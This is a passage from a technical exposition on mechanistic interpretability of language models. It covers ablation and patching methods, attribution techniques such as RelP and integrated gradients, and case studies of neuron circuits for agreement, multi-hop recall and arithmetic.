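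Suppose "are" leads by 4 logits in the intact model and by 0.5 in the fully ablated one. If the lead is 3.65 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the lead is 0.85 with only the other units, its completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. A circuit with high faithfulness and high completeness has left out a second set of units that can do the same job.

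### What to put in place of an activation

Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero. Mean ablation uses its average over a dataset, which preserves whatever all the prompts have in common. Resample ablation takes the value from an unrelated text, and activation patching takes it from a chosen partner prompt. For a unit n, a prompt x and its partner x′, the patching effect is

c(n) = m(x, with n set to its value on x′) − m(x)

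These replacements can differ a lot in strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on one scale. They studied prompts that ask whether a statement is true, in pairs where one statement is true and the other false. If a neuron has activation a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, with midpoint mid, then setting it to v is a dose of

λ = 2 (mid − v) / (a′ − a)

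The neuron's own value has a dose of 1, the partner's value (the neuron's value on the opposite prompt) −1 and the midpoint 0. If the neuron's own value is 4 and the partner's is 1, zero ablation is a dose of −1.67, which overshoots the partner's value and so more than reverses the true-or-false signal. If the two values are 4 and −4, zero ablation is a dose of 0, which removes the signal.

Ablation can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. If a neuron is at 0 on singular subjects and at 4 on plural ones, its mean of 2 may never occur. Even if each value is ordinary, setting hundreds of thousands of neurons to their means produces a combination that the later layers never received in training. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers have found faithfulness scores to be very sensitive to seemingly minor choices of ablation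 method.

Normalisation is one way this happens. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated an attention head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where the head had directly raised the correct logit the most. Zero ablation reduced the norm of the final residual stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75 per cent and resample ablation on 90.66 per cent. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that remains. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping.

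Patching from closely matched prompts and keeping each activation within its natural range both reduce the problem. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were close to linear for doses between −1 and 1 and levelled off below −1. A researcher can also check the conclusion by repeating the test with a second kind of ablation.

### Patches that work through dormant pathways

Researchers sometimes patch a direction across many neurons instead of a single neuron. This can produce an effect through a pathway that was inactive on both prompts, a problem Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023.

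Patching a direction can change the output even when the intact model doesn't use that direction to carry information. For example, suppose two hidden coordinates (p, q) are (1, 0) on the original prompt and (−1, 0) on the partner prompt, and the output depends only on q. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, because no later computation uses p, and q is 0 on both prompts. Along the direction (1, 1), however, the original vector's component is 0.71 and the partner's is −0.71. Replacing the original component with the partner's subtracts (1, 1), which gives (0, −1) and changes the output by −1. The direction therefore appears to carry the information, even though the prompts differ only in p, the effect comes from changing q, and the intact model never connects the two.

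This can easily happen in the hidden layer of an MLP block. In Llama 3.1 8B, each block maps 14,336 neurons to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so at least 10,240 dimensions of the hidden vector have no effect on the block's output, and any of them can serve as p. The risk is greatest when a researcher uses optimisation to find a direction with a large patching effect, because the search selects for such mixtures.

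One remedy is to split the direction into a part that changes the block's output and a part that doesn't, then patch each separately. In the example, neither part has an effect alone, which shows that the original result was an illusion. Checking whether the patched activations occur on real text also helps, since q is never −1 on either prompt. Patching whole neurons avoids mixing a neuron that varies with one that doesn't, but patching several at once can still produce a combination of activations that wouldn't occur naturally.

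### Direct effects and self-repair

Applying the logit lens to a unit's output, with the normalisation divisor from the original run, gives the unit's direct effect on a logit. Ablating the unit measures its total effect, which also includes how later blocks respond to the change. The direct and total effects often differ.

Rushing and Nanda define the gap as self-repair:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the unit's direct effect

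If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Tests on ordinary text found self-repair for many late heads in models from several families. The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven, and on some tokens removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) had already reported that disabling one attention layer makes another contribute more. The paper calls this surprising because models never undergo such damage in use, so the ability to compensate would have no benefit. Rushing and Nanda traced part of this self-repair, possibly 30 per cent, to normalisation, and part to a few MLP neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. When the earlier component is disabled, these neurons erase less. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and they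 doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that other neurons can appear to compensate for a removed neuron without anything switching on. Suppose neuron A adds 2 to a logit, and a later neuron B always subtracts half of what A adds, so together they add 1. Removing A takes away its 2 but also B's −1, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2. B appears to compensate, although it follows the same rule as before. They call a neuron like B a counterweight.

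To test this, they varied the dose instead of deleting a neuron. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then changed the true-or-false signal in these neurons step by step and measured each later unit's contribution to the verdict, E:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. A negative γ marks a counterweight, and a positive γ marks a relay, which passes the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. A unit that switched on only after the signal was lost would have given a flat line followed by a jump. The contribution of one neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3 8B went from −0.10 to +0.25 as the signal in the main neuron weakened and reversed.

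Of 81 later directions, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues had picked candidates whose token lists contained words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may differ for other units. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the effect they examined. The earlier figure of 30 per cent comes from attention heads on ordinary text, so the two figures need not conflict.

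If B is a permanent part of the model, 2 and 1 are both correct measurements of A. The first is A's direct contribution, and the second is its net effect after B responds. Reporting both avoids dismissing a unit as unimportant because another unit offsets its effect. Holding all later blocks at their original outputs during an ablation separates the two effects, and ablating A by several different amounts shows whether the response is gradual.

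### Estimating thousands of effects with gradients

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so patching each one separately on a six-token prompt would take about 2.75 million runs of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated c(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) × ∂m/∂n

The gradient measures how m responds to a tiny change in n, and the formula assumes that the response stays proportional over the whole change. This assumption can fail badly in deep networks. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates with the results of real patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates were useless there.

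Integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as zero or the value on the partner prompt, to the actual input:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i over the path from b to x

If the average is exact, the attributions to all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(b). We call this property conservation because its other name, completeness, is also the name of a circuit metric. The attributions still depend on the baseline b. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) found that in BERT, the baseline for attention strongly affected whether attributions for the parts of a layer agreed with those for the whole layer, while the MLP baseline had little effect. The usual way to adapt the method to neurons is to move each neuron's activation along its own path, as if it were an input to the model. Arora and colleagues point out that conservation need not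 hold for such adaptations.

Averaging gradients along a path helps detect one kind of effect that appears only when neurons are removed together. Suppose two neurons, each with activation 1, feed an output equal to their sum but capped at 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is zero because the sum is well above the cap. Single ablations and attribution patching therefore both give each neuron a score of zero, even though removing both neurons reduces the output to 0. Integrated gradients along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each neuron 0.5, because the output rises over the first half of the path.

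Changing one neuron at a time would miss this, however, so researchers also need to ablate candidate groups together. Ahmad and colleagues did so in the models where two neurons carried the verdict. At low doses, changing both moved the counterweights by more than the sum of the separate changes, because when only one neuron was changed, the other still carried part of the signal. The completeness metric is a further check, since a backup that the scores missed will preserve the behaviour after the circuit is removed.

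### RelP and the gated neuron

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the single backward pass but changes the rules for computing the gradient. The activations themselves stay the same. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who based their version on an older technique for explaining image classifiers and other networks. For a model such as Llama it has four rules:

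| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| SiLU(z) = z × σ(z) | Treat σ(z) as a constant |
| Gate term × up term | Halve the gradient to each |

The last two rules matter when deciding how much of a gated neuron's contribution should count towards each of its inputs. For example, a neuron with a gate input of 2, an up input of 1 and an output weight of 1 contributes SiLU(2) × 1 ≈ 1.76.

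| Method | Gate | Up | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set each input to zero separately | 1.76 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| Gradient times input | 2.18 | 1.76 | 3.94 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
| Frozen sigmoid, no halving | 1.76 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| RelP | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.76 |

With a gate value of 2 and an up value of 1, the neuron's output is SiLU(2) = 1.76. The slope of SiLU at 2 is 1.09, so gradient times input assigns 2 × 1.09 = 2.18 to the gate, which is already more than the whole output. It assigns another 1.76 to the up term, bringing the total to over twice the output. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.88 makes the neuron compute 0.88 × gate × up. Doubling both inputs then quadruples the output, and for any function with this property, gradient times input sums to exactly twice the output. The half rule corrects this by halving the attributions. Without it, the factor of two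 would compound at each gated MLP, and a path through ten of them would be counted 1,024 times.

With all four rules in place, a simple identity holds at every layer:

sum of (stream entry × its gradient) = the logit

The sum runs over all token positions and dimensions. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by Arora's team, states this property of RelP.

The equal split in the example satisfies conservation, but it is only a convention. Both inputs are necessary, and integrated gradients gives a different answer. Freezing the sigmoid also prevents the gate from closing. If the gate input fell from 2 to −2, the frozen neuron would contribute −1.76, while the real one would contribute −0.24. RelP can mislead when a task depends on a gate closing or on attention moving to a different token, so its scores need to be tested by ablation in the original model.

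In such tests on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects of real patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gain was smaller for attention outputs. For larger units, the advantage over plain gradients can disappear. Arora and colleagues ran a benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B in which the units were whole MLP blocks and attention heads. They scored each method by how far faithfulness was from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. RelP and the best version of attribution patching both averaged 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection.

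### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues used these tools to ask whether neurons are a worse basis for circuits than learned features, as earlier results had suggested. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of that performance took roughly 1,500 neurons.

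The task has four sentence patterns:

| Prompt | Correct verb |
|---|---|
| The parents | are |
| The athlete that the managers | like |
| The athlete that the managers like | does |
| The secretaries near the cars | have |

For each pattern, Arora and colleagues scored units on 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the resulting circuits on 40 more pairs. The metric was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They set each unit outside the circuit to its mean activation.

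Their first change was to use neurons, where previous comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output after the down projection. This accounts for the hundredfold reduction in circuit size described in the first section. The most important neurons were also spread more evenly through the model than the most important output coordinates, which were concentrated in the last two layers.

With integrated gradients, circuits still needed somewhat fewer SAE features than neurons. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP used one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. The advantage of hidden neurons over output coordinates also held in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, when scores were computed without partner prompts, and when zero ablation replaced mean ablation.

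The low count of 200 neurons depends on how the test works. The experiment ablated only the other MLP neurons, so every attention head kept working. Mean ablation also preserved the information that sentences in a pattern share, such as that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore had to supply only the information that distinguishes singular from plural, in sentences with a fixed structure.

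The important neurons respond to features relevant to the task. In a larger circuit of 500 units for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" were mostly in the middle layers. One of them, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the important neurons were in very late layers and responded to contexts for particular verb forms or pronouns. The automatic descriptions sometimes obscured these patterns. The layer-17 neuron's description was about words for "qualities or categories", and the researchers recognised the plural pattern only by looking at the examples that activated it most.

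A circuit also includes the links between its neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues scored up to half a million possible links. The scoring worked best when they blocked the gradient at the MLPs in between, so that each link measured only a direct effect. Links based on total effects count some influence twice. If A affects B only through C, the graph would contain a link from A to B as well as the links from A to C and from C to B. Even with direct effects, reaching 80 per cent faithfulness took about 100,000 links, far more than anyone could read.

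### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The second test used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic had studied the same kind of question in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders and found separate features for the city, the state and the capital. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether the neurons of a different model would show the same steps.

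For the Dallas question they kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the total of the top five logits, and removed 12 neurons by hand that appeared on every task at many positions. This left 257. From these they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
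| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Contexts where the name of a capital comes next |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Includes words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the State group, and each change fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state.

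One neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, had a surprisingly large effect by itself. Varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", on more than half of the 50 questions.

This is good evidence that the model computes the state as an intermediate step, because interfering with that step produces an incorrect answer of the expected kind. It is weaker evidence that the 23 neurons are the mechanism, because they make up less than a tenth of the circuit and the researchers chose them for their easily understood descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret. *ADAG* automates this interpretation by grouping a circuit's neurons and writing a description of each group.

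### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a related method in March 2025 that replaces the MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders. For a single prompt, they draw an attribution graph with four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, output logits, and the transcoder's error terms. The links are direct effects, calculated in the same way as those between transcoder features, with attention patterns and normalisation held fixed.

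Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every link and rescale each node's incoming links to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Keeping only the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of them. Influence is measured using absolute values, so a feature that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.

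In one attribution graph of how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote that word's first letter, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". Inhibiting the features for a word weakened the matching letter features, as the graph predicted.

Ameisen and colleagues explain that some of these confirmations are almost guaranteed. If feature A links directly to feature B, changing A while attention stays fixed will almost certainly change B, since the link is computed from the same weights. The informative test is whether the change carries on to a third feature and then to the output. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second. The whole replacement model and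 the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew quickly with each further layer.

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of nodes' inputs that come from features or embeddings, weighted by each node's influence on the output. It defines the replacement score as the share of paths from the prompt to the output that go entirely through features.

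Suppose a logit gets 80 per cent of its input from feature F and 20 per cent from an error node, and F gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is higher, at (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.67, because it also counts partly explained paths. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for transcoders trained separately on each layer. The completeness scores were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

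Part of that advantage comes from shorter paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in layer 1. Shorter chains have fewer places for an error node to interrupt them. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other across layers. If the model really does this, the cross-layer graph omits it and scores better as a result.

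The method does not work well on some prompts. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model had selected B. The model made that selection through its attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Graphs also leave out features that are inactive because another feature suppressed them, although their inactivity may determine the answer. Comparing a prompt where such a feature is suppressed with one where it is active can reveal these cases.

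### Neuron graphs compared with transcoder graphs

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the software for transcoder graphs freely available for open-weight models. A researcher studying a new model still needs a trained transcoder, while the model's neurons are available from the start. Graphs over all the neurons also have no error nodes, because the neurons reproduce the block's output exactly.

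Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons and found them much worse than either kind of transcoder, but they set every neuron below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the natural test would keep all the neurons and use attribution to choose among them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski built neuron graphs with RelP and compared them with transcoder graphs on 30 prompts, allowing the same number of active units per token. Between 10 and 100 units, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. With all neurons included, the replacement score is 1 by definition, so the comparison tests how few units are enough for a high score.

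The two kinds of graph overlap more than one would expect from their scores. Some transcoder features, called neuron features, closely copy a single neuron. In the last third of the layers, these made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in transcoder graphs for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38 per cent. In Gemma 3 4B the share was 56 to 61 per cent, and it hardly changed when Shabalin and Piotrowski pruned the graphs to the most influential nodes. In the early layers the share was at most a third and fell with pruning. A researcher tracing the late steps of a computation would therefore find many of the same units with either method, but the choice of method matters more for the early steps.

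## Case study: numbers, arithmetic and line lengths

Arithmetic suits detailed case studies because researchers know the right answer to every prompt and can compare a neuron's activation with any function of the inputs. The most complete explanation of an MLP computation so far comes from a tiny transformer trained on a single addition task.

### Modular addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model has 512 ReLU neurons and no normalisation. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these and much later learned to answer the rest, a delay known as grokking.

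The trained model treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number turns its angle by a whole number of circles, so adding angles automatically gives addition modulo 113. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of each input's angle, and the model combines them using two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

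sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The cosine and sine of wc are the same for every prompt, so fixed output weights can do this last step.

The model adds up these scores over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, because a single frequency separates the candidates poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 is one less than 113, but with k = 35 it scores −0.99.

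### How ReLU neurons multiply

The first two identities contain products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). A matrix can only add up multiples of its inputs, so the products must come from a nonlinear step. Squaring a sum would produce them, because (cos(wa) + cos(wb))² contains 2 cos(wa) cos(wb). ReLU is close enough to a quadratic function to have a similar effect, but it also produces terms that other neurons must cancel.

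Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons fit this description. A quadratic function of the sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in each one's activation. Two of the four attention heads also compute approximate products, so the MLP doesn't do all the multiplying.

They didn't explain how the ReLU neurons jointly produce the right terms, a gap that *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. That paper treats the MLP as doing numerical integration, with the sum over neurons approximating an integral. Eight neurons are enough to illustrate the idea. Give each neuron a phase φ, spaced 45 degrees apart, and the input cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ). Its output vector has length 1 and points at the angle 2φ. Now let wa be 30° and wb be 90°, so that the correct sum is 120°:

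| Phase φ | Input | After ReLU | Angle of output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0° |
| 45° | 1.67 | 1.67 | 90° |
| 90° | 1.50 | 1.50 | 180° |
| 135° | 0.45 | 0.45 | 270° |
| 180° to 315° | Negative | 0 | Same four angles again |

The outputs add up to (−0.63, 1.22), which points at 117°. More neurons would bring the angle closer to 120°. Without the ReLU, the total would be zero, because neurons with opposite phases have opposite inputs and the same output vector. This design also fails when wa and wb are 180° apart, because every neuron's input is then zero. Using several frequencies helps here too, since two numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

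### Ablations of the modular addition model

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the fitted quadratics. This raised the loss by 3 per cent and didn't change the accuracy. When they kept only the parts of the quadratics that depend on cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the loss fell to 77 per cent below the original. The original loss was only about 0.0000002, so the improvement has no practical value, but it shows that the discarded parts weren't helping.

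Ten directions in the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, carry the result to the logits. Removing everything else halved the loss. Removing only these ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. The explanation therefore accounts for nearly everything the MLP contributes, and no study of a full-sized language model has explained an MLP this fully.

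Interpreting the neurons also depended on choosing the right mathematical description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Its neurons seem to use every frequency at once when analysed with the waves that suit addition. But every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper replaced numbers with their exponents, the neurons fell into clean groups by frequency. So a neuron that looks uninterpretable may be simple under a description nobody has tried.

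### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Arithmetic that language models learn from ordinary text is harder to explain fully. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Across 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 gave valid years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

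To find the circuit, the researchers changed the start year's last two digits to 01 and passed the resulting activations along only selected paths. A component that normally promotes years after 32 then promotes years after 01, which makes the answers worse. The attention heads in the circuit move the start year to the last position, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 do the comparison (GPT-2 small numbers its layers from 0 to 11). MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year. MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the next 50 years, which limits how long the war can last. MLP 8 affects the logits mainly through the later MLPs. Changing its direct path to the logits reduced performance by 14 per cent, while changing its indirect paths reduced it by 39 per cent.

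The model kept 89.5 per cent of its performance when only this circuit received the true start year. When only the rest of the model received it, the model assigned a higher probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

Hanna and colleagues then examined the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10. Most had almost no effect on the task. No single neuron could compute greater-than, because a neuron's activation can only strengthen or weaken one pattern of promoted years, and the correct pattern changes with every start year. The ten most important neurons together roughly reproduced the comparison. For example, one neuron could suppress years up to 30 when the start year is above 30, and another could suppress years up to 60 when it is above 60. Together they would set the cutoff at 30 for a start year of 45 and at 60 for a start year of 70. Adding neurons would make the cutoff more precise.

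The circuit also works for price ranges, but it activates when it shouldn't. Given a prompt about a war that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still predicts a later year. Start years lie in numerical order along a curve in the MLPs' inputs, but removing the dimensions of this curve barely affected performance, so a clear geometric pattern alone does not show that the model uses it.

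### Heuristics and periodic numbers

Researchers have proposed two explanations for how larger models do addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes one of them, a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a narrow rule and their combined support is greatest for the correct answer. One neuron in layer 30 promotes tokens such as "5", "05" and "005". The paper classifies it under two rules, one for the result 005 and one for results from 4 to 6. The neuron's ten most promoted number tokens also include "948" and "891", which fit neither rule.

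Arora and colleagues found similar neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using attribution scores on 10,000 addition problems. A neuron in layer 21 distinguishes a particular last digit of the sum, and one in layer 28 does the same for the tens digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an even narrower learned feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

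The other explanation resembles the modular addition model. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a line for overall size, and add them by rotation. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already found that the outputs of MLP and attention blocks contain periodic components, and that these affect the answer.

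### Base-10 addition in 28 neurons

In May 2026, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues connected the periodic representations to particular neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They started from questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model answers this by adding 6 and 8 in base 10 and later converting 14 to February. It might have rotated around a circle of 12 instead, since months form a circle in its activations.

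To find where this happens, they used a trained search to find directions in the residual stream that carry a chosen quantity. If the directions are right, copying the values along them from one prompt to another changes the answer predictably. Just before the layer-18 MLP, the two inputs could be swapped separately in the questions about months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, swapping the month was about 80 percentage points less accurate, and swapping the result now worked. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months produced February. Copying from a question about months into an addition prompt produced the plain sum (or the sum plus 100) more than 60 per cent of the time.

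A search like this can find directions that work through dormant pathways, as described in the previous section, so evidence from individual neurons is valuable. Feucht and colleagues selected the layer-18 neurons whose output vectors overlapped most with the directions that carry the sum. The cutoff, which they chose by eye, left 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. The table shows the model's accuracy when they set different neurons in that layer to zero:

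| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept in layer 18 | The 28 neurons zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to addition. They don't account for all of the model's addition, since accuracy stays far above chance without them and both tests left every other layer intact.

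Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period write to the same plane of the residual stream, where the angle of their combined output gives the sum's position within that period. Feucht and colleagues plotted these outputs for the problem of finding the time four hours after 18:00. In the planes for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the neurons' outputs added up to vectors pointing towards 22.

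Gated neurons can compute the products in the trigonometric identities more directly than ReLU neurons can, because they multiply two terms. In one period-5 neuron, the gate opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up term responds when the number of hours to add is 1 more than a multiple of 5. On the questions about time, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between the gate and up weights in this way. On plain addition, both terms of every neuron respond to both numbers.

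### Working through 36 + 59

The table shows this account applied to 36 + 59. A number's angle for period T is its remainder after division by T, divided by T and multiplied by 360°. For period 10, 36 has a remainder of 6, so its angle is six tenths of a full circle, or 216°.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What this says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
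| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 20 | 288° | 342° | 270° | 15, 35, 55, 75, 95 and so on |
| 50 | 259° | 65° | 324° | 45, 95, 145 and so on |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

When the model adds 36 and 59, the sum 6 + 9 wraps around the period-10 circle. The longer periods use the full values of both numbers, so they already include the carry, and no separate step moves the 1 to the tens column.

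How later layers convert these angles into an answer is still unknown, but the scoring rule from the modular addition model shows why the short periods help. If every period has equal weight, 95 scores 6 and 94 scores 3.06. Without period 2, the scores are 5 and 4.06, so the lead falls from 2.94 to 0.94. Similarly, when Feucht and colleagues ablated the two period-2 neurons on the questions about months, probability shifted to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. These neurons have nearly identical output vectors, but one always has a negative activation, so they push in opposite directions.

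Under the same rule, 195 gets the same score as 95, because the two differ by a multiple of every period. This fits the extra answers that were 100 too high when researchers copied a sum from a question about months. The model needs other information to determine the hundreds digit.

The rows for periods 50 and 100 are the least certain. With only the 28 neurons active in layer 18, most of the additional errors occurred when both numbers were large, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods. Setting the sum by hand worked only when the researchers made the periodic components ten times stronger than normal, and even then it failed on some prompts, so other parts of the model must contribute to the answer. The evidence comes from one model and covers only addition.

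### Do the two explanations conflict?

The heuristic account describes what each neuron responds to, and the periodic account describes how the outputs of a group combine, but both largely describe the same kind of neuron. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, but it also has a period of 10. Rules about even and odd sums correspond to period 2, and rules about approximate size could correspond to long periods. The examples also come from different depths. The neurons for particular digits and results are in layers 21 to 30, so they may convert the sum computed in layer 18 into tokens, though nobody has traced this connection.

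The two accounts conflict over whether the rules share a representation of the sum. Copying a few directions from "6+8=" into a prompt about months made Llama 3.1 8B answer "February", which we would have no reason to expect if the rules were independent. On this point, the results favour the periodic account. A model with a shared representation can still make mistakes. When Llama answered prompts such as "twenty months after October" wrongly, it had often computed the correct sum but failed to convert it to a month.

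### Transcoder features for the same neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether transcoders for layer 18 reveal the same mechanism. They selected features from three transcoders using the overlap criterion that had identified the 28 neurons, which gave 50, 48 and 87 features. These features have the same periods, and most are neuron features, meaning they closely copy a single neuron's weights.

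Subtracting the contributions of all 87 such features in that transcoder from the MLP's output reduced addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent, and zeroing the 28 neurons in the same setup reduced it to 23.6 per cent. The transcoder therefore recovers most of the mechanism but spreads it over about three times as many units.

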